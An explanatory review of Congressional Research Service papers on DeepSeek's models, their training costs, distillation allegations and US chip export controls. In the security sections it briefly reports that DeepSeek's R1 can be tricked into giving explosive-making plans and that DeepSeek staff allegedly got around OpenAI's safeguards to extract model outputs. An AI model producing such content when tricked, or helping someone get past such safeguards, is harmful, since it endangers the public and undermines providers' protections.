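# The Congressional Research Service on DeepSeek and China's AI Capabilities

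## What the Congressional Research Service is and what it has published on Chinese AI

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the research staff of the United States Congress and an agency within the Library of Congress. Its analysts brief lawmakers on nearly every subject Congress considers, including, since July 2025, DeepSeek, an AI start-up in Hangzhou, China. Around the turn of 2025, DeepSeek released two models that, by the company's own figures, performed about as well as leading American models and cost far less to train. The United States had begun blocking sales of the most advanced AI chips to China more than two years earlier, and members of Congress wanted to know whether those restrictions had failed. Five CRS papers are relevant to that question and to China's AI capabilities more widely: one on DeepSeek, one on chip exports, two on China's state planning and one on removing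 Chinese models from federal agencies.

### Staff for both parties

By law, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) works only for Congress. Its *About Site & FAQs* describes it as shared staff to the committees and members of both chambers, regardless of party. Its analysts do not take questions from the public. They help with a bill before it is drafted, during hearings and floor debate, and after it becomes law, when Congress checks how an agency is carrying it out.

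Much of this help is private. CRS writes memoranda for individual members, and only the member who requested one may release it, according to *What is a CRS report?*, a guide on EveryCRSReport.com. Any office in Congress could read CRS's public papers on Chinese AI, but a member with a more specific question about DeepSeek could ask for a confidential answer.

Congressional committees, unlike CRS, are made up of politicians, can hold hearings and write bills, and usually publish reports that argue for something. In April 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation called *DeepSeek Unmasked*, with a subtitle about the party's "latest tool for spying". Its suggestions included a rule against federal purchases of AI systems built on Chinese models, with exceptions for intelligence work and research, according to *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers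 a Wide U.S. Policy Response* by the law firm Wiley. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November 2026 has five findings and then a long chapter of recommendations, which CRS papers don't have, under headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also works for Congress, as its auditor. It examines how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes, and it often tells them what to fix. A GAO paper on semiconductors opens with the more than $50 billion that Congress set aside for the domestic chip industry in 2022 and the Commerce Department's account of what its export controls achieve. CRS analysts read, compare and summarise rather than audit, and the CRS chip paper cites mostly government notices, press reports and think-tank studies.

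CRS's nonpartisan standing has a legal basis. The section of the U.S. Code on the *Congressional Research Service* directs the Librarian of Congress to grant CRS "complete research independence". It also requires CRS to work "without partisan bias", wording that Congress kept from an older law when it renamed the Legislative Reference Service in 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), staff examine all sides of an issue and present the impact of proposed alternatives. They describe what Congress could do without recommending that it do so. Most papers do this in an "Issues for Congress" section near the end, using verbs such as "may", "might" and "could".

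A paper that makes no recommendations can still favor one side through the options it lists. In the chip paper, Karen M. Sutter recommends nothing and gives the views of people who want looser controls as well as those who want tighter ones. But the options she lists for Congress include writing existing controls into statute, demanding more reports from the Commerce Department and considering further controls, and do not include loosening them.

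### How the papers became public

For most of its history, CRS distributed its reports only to members of Congress (Federal Depository Library Program, *CRS Reports in Scope of the FDLP*), although members could share copies and often did. The public had no complete official source, and the campaign group Demand Progress (2018) had pressed for one. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2018 (P.L. 115-141), which became law on 23 March 2018, required the Librarian of Congress to set up a free public website for CRS Reports. Demand Progress put the number of reports at roughly 3,000 a year.

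The U.S. Code's *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports* (2021) excludes confidential work and defines a "CRS Report" as the formal Report series plus certain papers on appropriations. It only encourages the CRS director to release other non-confidential products. The shorter papers went online in March 2019, when the Library of Congress' *New CRS Content Now Online* (2019) announced them as additional product types. On a plain reading of the law, only the chip paper of the two must be published, and the public can read the DeepSeek paper because CRS and the Library chose to publish that kind of document.

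The same law requires every Report to carry a notice that the public should not rely on it for anything beyond understanding what CRS has told Congress. CRS also cautions that its products "are not designed to provide comprehensive coverage of the academic literature". This caution is relevant when a product has only two pages to cover both the engineering of a language model and the politics around it.

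### In Focus, Insight and Report

Three CRS formats are relevant here, each identified by the prefix of the paper's number. An In Focus (IF) is a two-page briefing for busy readers. An Insight (IN) is a short analysis of a fast-moving or narrow subject; the Library of Congress gave volcano early warning systems as an example. A Report (R) has footnotes and can run from several pages to more than a hundred.

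The DeepSeek paper, IF13051, is an In Focus, though it resembles an Insight in being short and covering a recent event. CRS first published the catalogue of its own AI papers as an Insight, Harris and Roan's *Artificial Intelligence*, and later turned it into a Report.

The earliest of the five Congressional Research Service (CRS) papers is *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The chip paper, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), followed within two months. The planning papers are *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) and *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026), the latter an update of an earlier CRS paper. The latest of the five is *Removing PRC Artificial Intelligence Models from Federal Agencies*, where PRC stands for the People's Republic of China. Targeted News Service carried a notice of it on 24 October 2026, four days after the Department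 of Homeland Security order that the paper opens with.

| Number | Subject | Date | Author | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF13051 | DeepSeek's models | 1 July 2025 | Laurie Harris | In Focus, two-page format |
| R48642 | Export controls on advanced chips | 22 August 2025; updated 19 September 2025 | Karen M. Sutter | Report, nine numbered pages in the August version |
| IF13204 | China's 15th Five-Year Plan | 16 April 2026 | No name in the web text | In Focus, two-page format |
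| IF10964 | Made in China 2025 and related policies | Updated 1 June 2026 | No name in the web text | In Focus, two-page format |
| IF13336 | Removing Chinese AI models from federal agencies | October 2026 | Chris Jaikaran | In Focus, two-page format |

The cover of the August version of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (R48642, 2025) names Sutter, a Specialist in Asian Trade and Finance, as its only author. Harris writes on science and technology policy and Jaikaran on cybersecurity. So a trade specialist covered the chip rules and a technology analyst covered the models, and each paper refers readers elsewhere for the other subject. CRS revised the chip paper after four weeks, so anyone quoting it needs to give the date of the version. The revision added that month's government actions and a table of the chips that the American company Nvidia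 had modified for sale in China.

The best guide to how much of the Congressional Research Service's AI work concerns China is its catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), numbered R48909 and last updated on 20 November 2026. The catalogue has about 75 entries, counting videos, under twelve headings that range from elections to health care. Only two entries have Chinese models as their subject. Harris's DeepSeek paper is listed under generative AI, and Jaikaran's removal paper, the newer of the two, is listed under defence and national security.

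That count understates the attention CRS has paid to China, because the catalogue leaves out papers that discuss AI only in passing, including Sutter's chip paper and both planning papers. A congressional aide who searched the catalogue for DeepSeek would find the account of its models but not the fuller account of the chip controls meant to hold such models back.

### The terms the papers use

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write code or summarise documents. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. V3 has 671 billion of them. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions.

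A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT, or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. CRS calls DeepSeek's models "open source", as the company does, but notes that DeepSeek withheld its training code and complete training data. Outsiders can therefore run V3 but cannot reproduce its training.

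The difference between DeepSeek's app and its model matters in practice for lawmakers. The chatbot app sends what people type to the company's servers, most of them in China. The same model can be downloaded and run on an American company's own machines without sending anything to DeepSeek, and a ban on the app would not affect those copies.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains the weaker model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The technique is common, and DeepSeek used it openly to make small versions of R1. Disputes arise when the stronger model belongs to someone else. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid.

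An export control forbids the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips, mainly in two ways. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that sellers need a licence to supply that company. It can also restrict a type of product, such as every chip above a certain level of performance, for all buyers in China. The second method gives manufacturers a reason to design chips that perform just below the limit. Nvidia did this with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek says it trained its models on the H800, which BIS added to the controls in October 2023.

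### January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, and R1 and its free chatbot app in January 2025. At the end of January, the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, a position OpenAI had previously held. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek stopped accepting new users, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its servers. The company was less than two years old, and its only funder was reportedly High-Flyer, a hedge fund created by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng.

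The first worry in Washington was about data. Texas had already barred the DeepSeek app from state government devices in January when Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, prepared a federal version (Fortune, 2025). Both sat on the House Intelligence Committee. They modeled the bill, which became H.R. 1121, on the ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on government devices. Gottheimer also asked for a classified briefing on DeepSeek. LaHood made a broader argument for the bill, saying in ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* that the technology race with the Chinese Communist Party was "not one the United States can afford to lose".

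Members of Congress also asked about DeepSeek's chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee raised possible violations of export law. In April, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House select committee wrote to Nvidia's chief executive that DeepSeek's success "suggests that loopholes or indirect channels may still exist" (letter summarised by the law firm Mintz, 2025). Loopholes were only one possible explanation. If DeepSeek had bought its H800s before October 2023, it had broken no rule, and the problem was the limits BIS had originally set. If it had obtained banned chips through a third country, the rule was sound but poorly enforced. If it had learned to do more with fewer and slower chips, stricter limits or better enforcement might have made its work harder but would not have stopped it.

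## The July 2025 paper on DeepSeek's models

Laurie Harris's two-page paper for the Congressional Research Service (CRS) is largely about how DeepSeek could have built strong models with few, slow chips. Harris attributes nearly every technical statement to the company, using words such as "reportedly" and "purported", and links to the papers DeepSeek published with the models. Those papers support most of Harris's account but contradict it on memory, one date and how much DeepSeek explained.

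### The models

V3 is the general-purpose model. Harris reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, it scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a fair summary, though the results varied by test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists V3 at 59.1%, GPT-4o at 49.9% and Claude at 65.0%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, V3 scored 24.9%, lower than both.

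R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, slightly above the 79.2% scored by its closest rival, OpenAI's o1. On SimpleQA, R1 scored only 30.1%, while o1 scored 47.0%. The DeepSeek team took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

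DeepSeek trained R1 on top of V3-Base, the raw model before any conversational training. But the finished V3 of December 2024 had already learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The order was therefore less simple than in Harris's account, where DeepSeek built V3 and then R1.

Harris also writes that other companies "subsequently" released smaller, cheaper reasoning models, and gives OpenAI's o1-mini as an example. But OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, four months before R1, and Guo and colleagues used it as one of their baselines. The mistake makes DeepSeek look like the pioneer of small reasoning models. Harris makes a smaller mistake in calling V3 and R1 DeepSeek's "latest" models in July 2025. DeepSeek had released an updated V3 in March, called V3-0324, which *Challenges and Applications of Large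 Language Models* (2025) describes.

DeepSeek used distillation to make the six smaller models it released with R1. It took four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained each on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning problems. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones.

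### How DeepSeek reduced the work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. V3's router scores the experts against the token and picks the top eight. The model then combines their outputs with those of shared experts, which process every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

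A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

Harris writes that because each expert is smaller, "less memory is needed to train the model". This is wrong because the router may send data to any expert at any moment, so all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory. At 8 bits each they would fill 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H800s, and training needs several times more than that to store its other numbers. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but requires more memory and more traffic between chips.

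Sending tokens to experts in other servers took about as long as the computing itself. DeepSeek had also divided V3's layers into 16 successive stages, each on its own chips, and in such a pipeline some chips have to wait for others to finish. DualPipe, which Harris correctly describes as running computation and communication at the same time, feeds small batches of text into both ends of the pipeline at once. A chip can then compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit.

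The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for the idle time. Under a standard schedule it is (P − 1)(F + B), where P is the number of stages, F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, and B is the time for the backward pass, which computes corrections to the parameters. Under DualPipe it is (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W), where F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap, and W is the time for the part of the backward pass that deals with the weights. With 16 stages, the multiplier falls from 15 to 7. But DualPipe required DeepSeek to keep two copies of the parameters, which Harris doesn't mention.

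DeepSeek also saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid tensor parallelism, a method that splits each layer's arithmetic among several chips and requires them to exchange data constantly. The H800's slow links would probably have hurt that method most.

FP8 training stores many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. It also risks rounding errors, because 8 bits can represent at most 256 values and a single very large number can squeeze all the others into a small part of the range. DeepSeek's engineers therefore scaled the values passing through the model in small groups of 128, and the weights in blocks of 128 by 128. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long sums, so they moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. They kept the parts of the model most sensitive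 to rounding at 16 or 32 bits. Harris writes that all this came "without loss of accuracy". DeepSeek makes a similar claim, reporting that in trials on two smaller models the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For each question, R1 wrote 16 answers. On mathematics problems, software gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer therefore gets a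 higher adjusted score on a question the model usually gets wrong than on an easy one.

The older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model of similar size to predict the score. GRPO doesn't need this model, which saves memory and computation. Guo and colleagues found that the older method came close to GRPO's results after careful tuning, so GRPO's advantage was mainly this saving.

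Harris contrasts GRPO with training that relies on human testers, which conflates two separate savings. GRPO eliminates the second model, while automatic scoring replaces human testers only where a program can check the answer. For writing and other open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained a separate model to judge the answers, and people rewrote and checked some of R1's early training examples.

### The $5.6 million

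Harris gives V3's training cost as less than $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, rather than by adding up its bills. It used the same method for R1 in a revised paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, after Harris's paper. R1-Zero in the table is a trial version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

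| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

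V3's 2,788,000 chip-hours, spread across 2,048 chips, come to 1,361 hours, or just under 57 days. R1 used 512 chips and added about 5% to the cost, bringing the total for both models to $5.87 million.

The hours are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text would require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the hours of the main run, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's theoretical maximum at 16 bits.

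DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and trial runs, including any failed experiments, from the $5.6 million figure for V3. The figure also omits salaries and the price of buying the chips. Harris, citing outside analysts, puts the chip purchases in the tens of millions of dollars. R1's figure omits the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips. Harris compares the $5.6 million with an estimate of $79 million for GPT-4, but GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and training had become cheaper for everyone in the meantime. The $5.6 million is a reasonable price for the chip time in V3's final run, but a poor guide to what a new competitor would have to spend.

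Harris also writes that DeepSeek credits "engineering optimizations" for the low cost while "leaving out precise explanations". This is the clearest mistake in the paper. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the phrase "engineering optimizations" introduces DualPipe, and pages of detail follow, including the formulas and block sizes described above. DeepSeek did withhold the code and the full data.

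### What Harris put before Congress

Apart from a paragraph on export controls, Harris lists four issues for Congress: transparency, investment, security and the "AI race". On investment, Harris reports that DeepSeek's low costs led some people to question whether AI needs such expensive data centers, then lists commitments of up to $500 billion for the American Stargate venture and up to €200 billion in the European Union. Harris doesn't answer the question. Cheaper training wouldn't settle it, because a company that gets more out of each chip may want to buy more of them.

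On security, Harris cites Cisco researchers who found that R1 failed to block harmful requests, and adds that hackers had misused Google's Gemini as well. DeepSeek concedes much of this. Guo and colleagues write that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. They rate the model's own safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o, and better when DeepSeek adds a separate risk-control system. Anyone who downloads the weights has to supply their own risk-control system. DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside assessment of a newer model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It agreed the fee in advance and had no veto over the findings.

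On censorship, Harris writes that, according to critics, China's internet regulator tests models for "core socialist values" and the models restrict answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and the status of Taiwan. The House select committee reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed answers on sensitive subjects in 85% of cases, through both a filter that deletes answers and biases in the model itself. Harris does not distinguish between the two, but lawmakers need the distinction because a company that runs V3 on its own servers avoids the filter in DeepSeek's app but keeps any bias in the weights.

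The two documents differ most in how they handle claims about the Chinese state. Harris writes that "others have claimed" that DeepSeek is "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Those words link to an article about OpenAI, a competitor that had called DeepSeek state-controlled while asking for bans on Chinese models. A reader of the printed page would not know where the claim came from. The committee called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and described its ties to the state as significant. Its evidence was that the company operates in a state-subsidized technology corridor in Hangzhou and has links to state-backed suppliers and a state laboratory. But the committee also examined corporate records and found that Liang Wenfeng controls the company, so the evidence shows that DeepSeek is close to the state, but not that the state controls it.

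Harris reports OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek copied from ChatGPT, and adds that other experts think it would be hard to prove. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It relied on meetings with American AI executives and a letter from OpenAI. All of these sources had a commercial interest in the answer, but the letter was specific. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. Harris lists the investigation among the government's responses but doesn't report the committee's finding or the evidence for it. Careful attribution kept CRS from endorsing a rival's accusation, but left members of Congress without the details they would need to judge it.

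### The distillation evidence since then

The accusation has since gained official backing. Anthropic made its own allegations in February 2026, and a White House memo addressed the subject in April. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. The agencies say DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data DeepSeek obtained this way.

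According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and neither could have helped train the R1 of January 2025. Perhaps the agencies mean later models in the V3 series. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, are old enough to have contributed to the original R1 and V3.

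DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add such material deliberately. That statement covers only the first stage of training. R1-Zero is better evidence in DeepSeek's favor. During reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues gave it only problems and automatic scores, with no worked solutions, and its AIME result rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If they describe the experiment accurately, R1's skill at mathematics came mostly from trial and error.

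Both accounts could be largely true. The abilities that NSA, CISA and FBI list as stolen include legal work, creative writing, coaching and answering questions. These are mostly areas where no program can check whether an answer is right, so DeepSeek's automatic scoring would have helped little and a stronger model's answers would have been most useful.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Harris wrote in July 2025 that recent analysis "suggested that China-based models are catching up". The first detailed government tests were less favorable to DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models scored higher on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US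 AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, which weakens the case for the "lower costs to train and run" that Harris listed among their distinguishing features. CAISI is not a neutral judge, because part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI, but its results include plain test scores.

DeepSeek then lost its lead within China. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model yet, though behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier when CAISI (2026) tested it in April 2026.

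By October the gap looked much smaller. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for the best model, which was Anthropic's. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). Lea warned that such rankings change. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) notes that other Chinese developers are increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances. In the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth overall, three points behind the best American model, according to the South Korean reporter 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). DeepSeek was second in cybersecurity, which had been one of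 its weakest areas a year earlier.

The eight-month and 3% figures can both be right. CAISI used a suite of tests to measure how long ago American models had reached V4 Pro's level, while Lea compared scores on a single benchmark for a model released five months later. A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly, but if they all score near the top of the same test, the difference in points can look small even if the lag hasn't changed.

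## Whether export controls work: the DeepSeek question and the September 2025 chip report

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper on DeepSeek, by Laurie Harris, has one paragraph on export controls. It describes a debate over whether controls slow AI development abroad or have "instead spurred more cost-effective approaches". They could do both, because a company short of chips may learn to use them better and still make less progress than it would have with more.

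Seven weeks after Harris's report, CRS published Karen M. Sutter's chip report, R48642, which mentions DeepSeek's models only in a parenthesis. It states as fact that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, whereas Harris writes that the company "claims" to have used them. Neither analyst works out what DeepSeek shows about the export controls, but Sutter explains the rules in enough detail for a reader to try.

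### From companies to chips

During Donald Trump's first term, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly restricted companies by name. It put Huawei and others on the Entity List, and in 2020 it extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Companies that weren't on the list could avoid these controls, so in October 2022 BIS restricted advanced chips, and the machines that make them, for every buyer in China. It tightened the chip limits in October 2023, and in December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

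In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration proposed worldwide export controls, called the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and 18 partner countries would have needed no licences. Most other countries would have faced a limit on the total computing power they could buy, and BIS would normally have refused sales to China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

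### How a limit becomes a design target

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by slowing the links between chips without reducing their computing power. It did this with the A800, a version of its A100, and then with the H800, both of which had links of 400 GB/s.

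In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do in a second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's published speeds already count each step as two operations, so TPP is the published speed times the bit length. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H800 has the same TPP, more than three times the new limit of 4,800.

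Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which performs 296 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 2,368. BIS had also set lower TPP limits for chips with high computing power for their area. One started at 2,400, just over 1% above the H20's TPP. Another started at 1,600 but covered only chips with a density of at least 3.2 TPP points per square millimetre. The H20's density is 2.9 because it uses the H100's large 814-square-millimetre die.

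| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Blocked October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Blocked October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |

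The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory, and it regained the full link speed that the new rule no longer measured. That makes it poor for training and good for running finished models. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every parameter involved from memory. Reading the 37 gigabytes that DeepSeek's V3 model uses per token would take about 9 milliseconds at the H20's memory speed and 11 at the H100's, while the arithmetic takes well under one. (In practice V3 needs several chips, and serving many users at once makes arithmetic matter more.)

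The CRS papers contain some errors about this history. Harris dates the first rule to November 2022, but BIS issued it in October, as Sutter's timeline shows. Sutter gives 600 GB/s as the original link speed of both the A100 and the H100. That is right for the A100, but the standard server version of the H100 has 900 GB/s, and only a plug-in card version has 600. Nvidia therefore cut the H800's link speed by more than half, not by a third, so DeepSeek had a harder problem to solve than Sutter's figures suggest.

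Sutter also dates the H800 to October 2022, but cites a Reuters story from March 2023 reporting the new chip. Chinese companies had about seven months, not a year, to buy it legally.

### Other gaps, and China's response

The Congressional Research Service report describes several gaps in the export controls, including redesigned chips. The Entity List covers only the subsidiaries it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium, reportedly along with some research teams. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed buying American technology. Even listed companies can get licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly approved more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

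BIS is also slow. According to some experts Sutter cites, Huawei made its Ascend AI chips at factories that BIS had been told about but had not listed. BIS kept AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, on a list of trusted buyers until December 2024. Buyers who expect new rules can stockpile while the rules are being written. Antitrust terms that China set in 2020 make stockpiling easier by requiring Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

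Overseas data centers create a different problem because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. Harris had already noted speculation that DeepSeek might do so. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted this kind of access.

China has its own controls on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. China also uses its regulators against the chip companies. After the United States approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip. Sutter suggests such complaints may be a way to press for better chips.

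### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the model's design supports this. Each H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of them just to move data between chips. This left fewer units for computation, a tradeoff that makes most sense on hardware with slow links.

DeepSeek's total stock of chips is less certain. Its funder, High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to many more chips, and the House select committee used the firm's figures: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. DeepSeek could have bought all of these legally at some point except the H100s. The H100s make up a sixth of the chips but about 36% of the computing power when each chip is weighted by its score in the table.

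Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek has H100s. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of them and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Harris mentions White House and FBI inquiries into purchases through Singapore, but neither CRS paper reports the outcome of those inquiries.

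Evidence of evasion is stronger for later Chinese models. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading one shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. This suggests that clever engineering does not fully substitute for better chips, since Chinese developers would otherwise have little reason to seek out banned ones.

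### What follows from DeepSeek's success

V3 is weak evidence that export controls fail, because the H800 was legal when DeepSeek could have bought it. V3 shows that the 2022 limit was badly drawn, which BIS had concluded 14 months before the model came out. Chips also last for years, so a ban in late 2023 could not have had much effect on a model trained in 2024 with hardware bought earlier.

Efficiency does not remove the advantage of having more chips. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies could use them too. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which a company with 100,000 similar chips could in principle supply in 28 hours. Some of DeepSeek's savings, such as those from its mixture-of-experts design, had little to do with the controls. Harris notes that Microsoft, Google and Meta had reported lower costs from such models in 2022. DeepSeek's work on slow links between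 chips is a better example of controls forcing an invention.

AI companies need computing power to answer users as well as to train models, and the long answers of reasoning models such as R1 take much more of it. In February 2025, weeks after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts because it was short of server capacity.

Export controls can delay China from building a model with some fixed level of ability, such as one that can run serious cyberattacks, but they probably can't prevent it, because every gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips China needs. This is a better argument against the controls than the one people usually draw from DeepSeek. If Washington's goal is instead to keep American companies ahead, efficiency gains that everyone shares do little harm.

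### Allen and Thierer

Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued for export controls in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Allen accepts that DeepSeek's engineering was good, but points out that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. Allen blames past failures on loose limits and poor enforcement. Huawei, for example, used front companies to get large numbers of AI chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Allen recommends tighter rules and more funding for BIS.

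Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified alongside Allen at a House science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025. He doubts that Washington can contain a technology that spreads as easily as AI, and worries that broad restrictions will hurt American companies and encourage Chinese ones to build their own alternatives. He would rather Congress keep regulation light at home and support American open models.

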